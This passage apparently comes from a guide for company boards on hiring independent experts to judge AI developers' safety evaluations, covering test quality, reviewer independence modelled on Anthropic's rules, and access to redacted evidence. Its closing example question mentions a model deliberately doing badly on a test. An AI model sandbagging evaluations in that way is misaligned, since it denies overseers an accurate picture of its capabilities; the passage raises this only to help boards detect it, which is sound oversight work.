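A board doesn't need a consultant to summarise a policy. A summary may turn "will strive to" into "will", and the director would lose the most useful information in the document, which is how firmly the company has committed itself. Outside help is worth paying for when a decision depends on something the director can't settle with the six questions.

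A developer's board usually needs an expert who can judge the quality of a test. If management argues that a model is safely below a threshold, the expert should be able to tell whether the test would have detected the danger. The directors also need help when redefining a threshold changes the result, or when management relies on a forecast. An investor's board may need the same kind of expert for a day, to find out whether a disagreement between a company and its reviewer matters. The hospital's board has less use for a specialist in catastrophic risk. It should hire a contract lawyer, a security auditor and a clinician who has tested medical software.

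The adviser should be independent, and Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports are a good model. The people doing the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies. A board that uses these rules will have fewer candidates, because experts in this field often know each other well.

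An adviser's access to the evidence matters as much as their independence. Because of Anthropic's redactions, an expert who reads only the published version of METR's study can't check its conclusions. A developer's board can give its adviser the full documents, but a customer or an investor usually can't. They should ask the adviser which conclusions would change if the missing evidence turned out to be bad.

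The board should also ask the adviser a narrow question and request a two-page answer. For example, it could ask, "Would this test have caught a model that was deliberately doing badly on it?" A director can use the answer at the next meeting, whereas a broad question such as "Is this company safe?" will produce a long report that nobody can act on.
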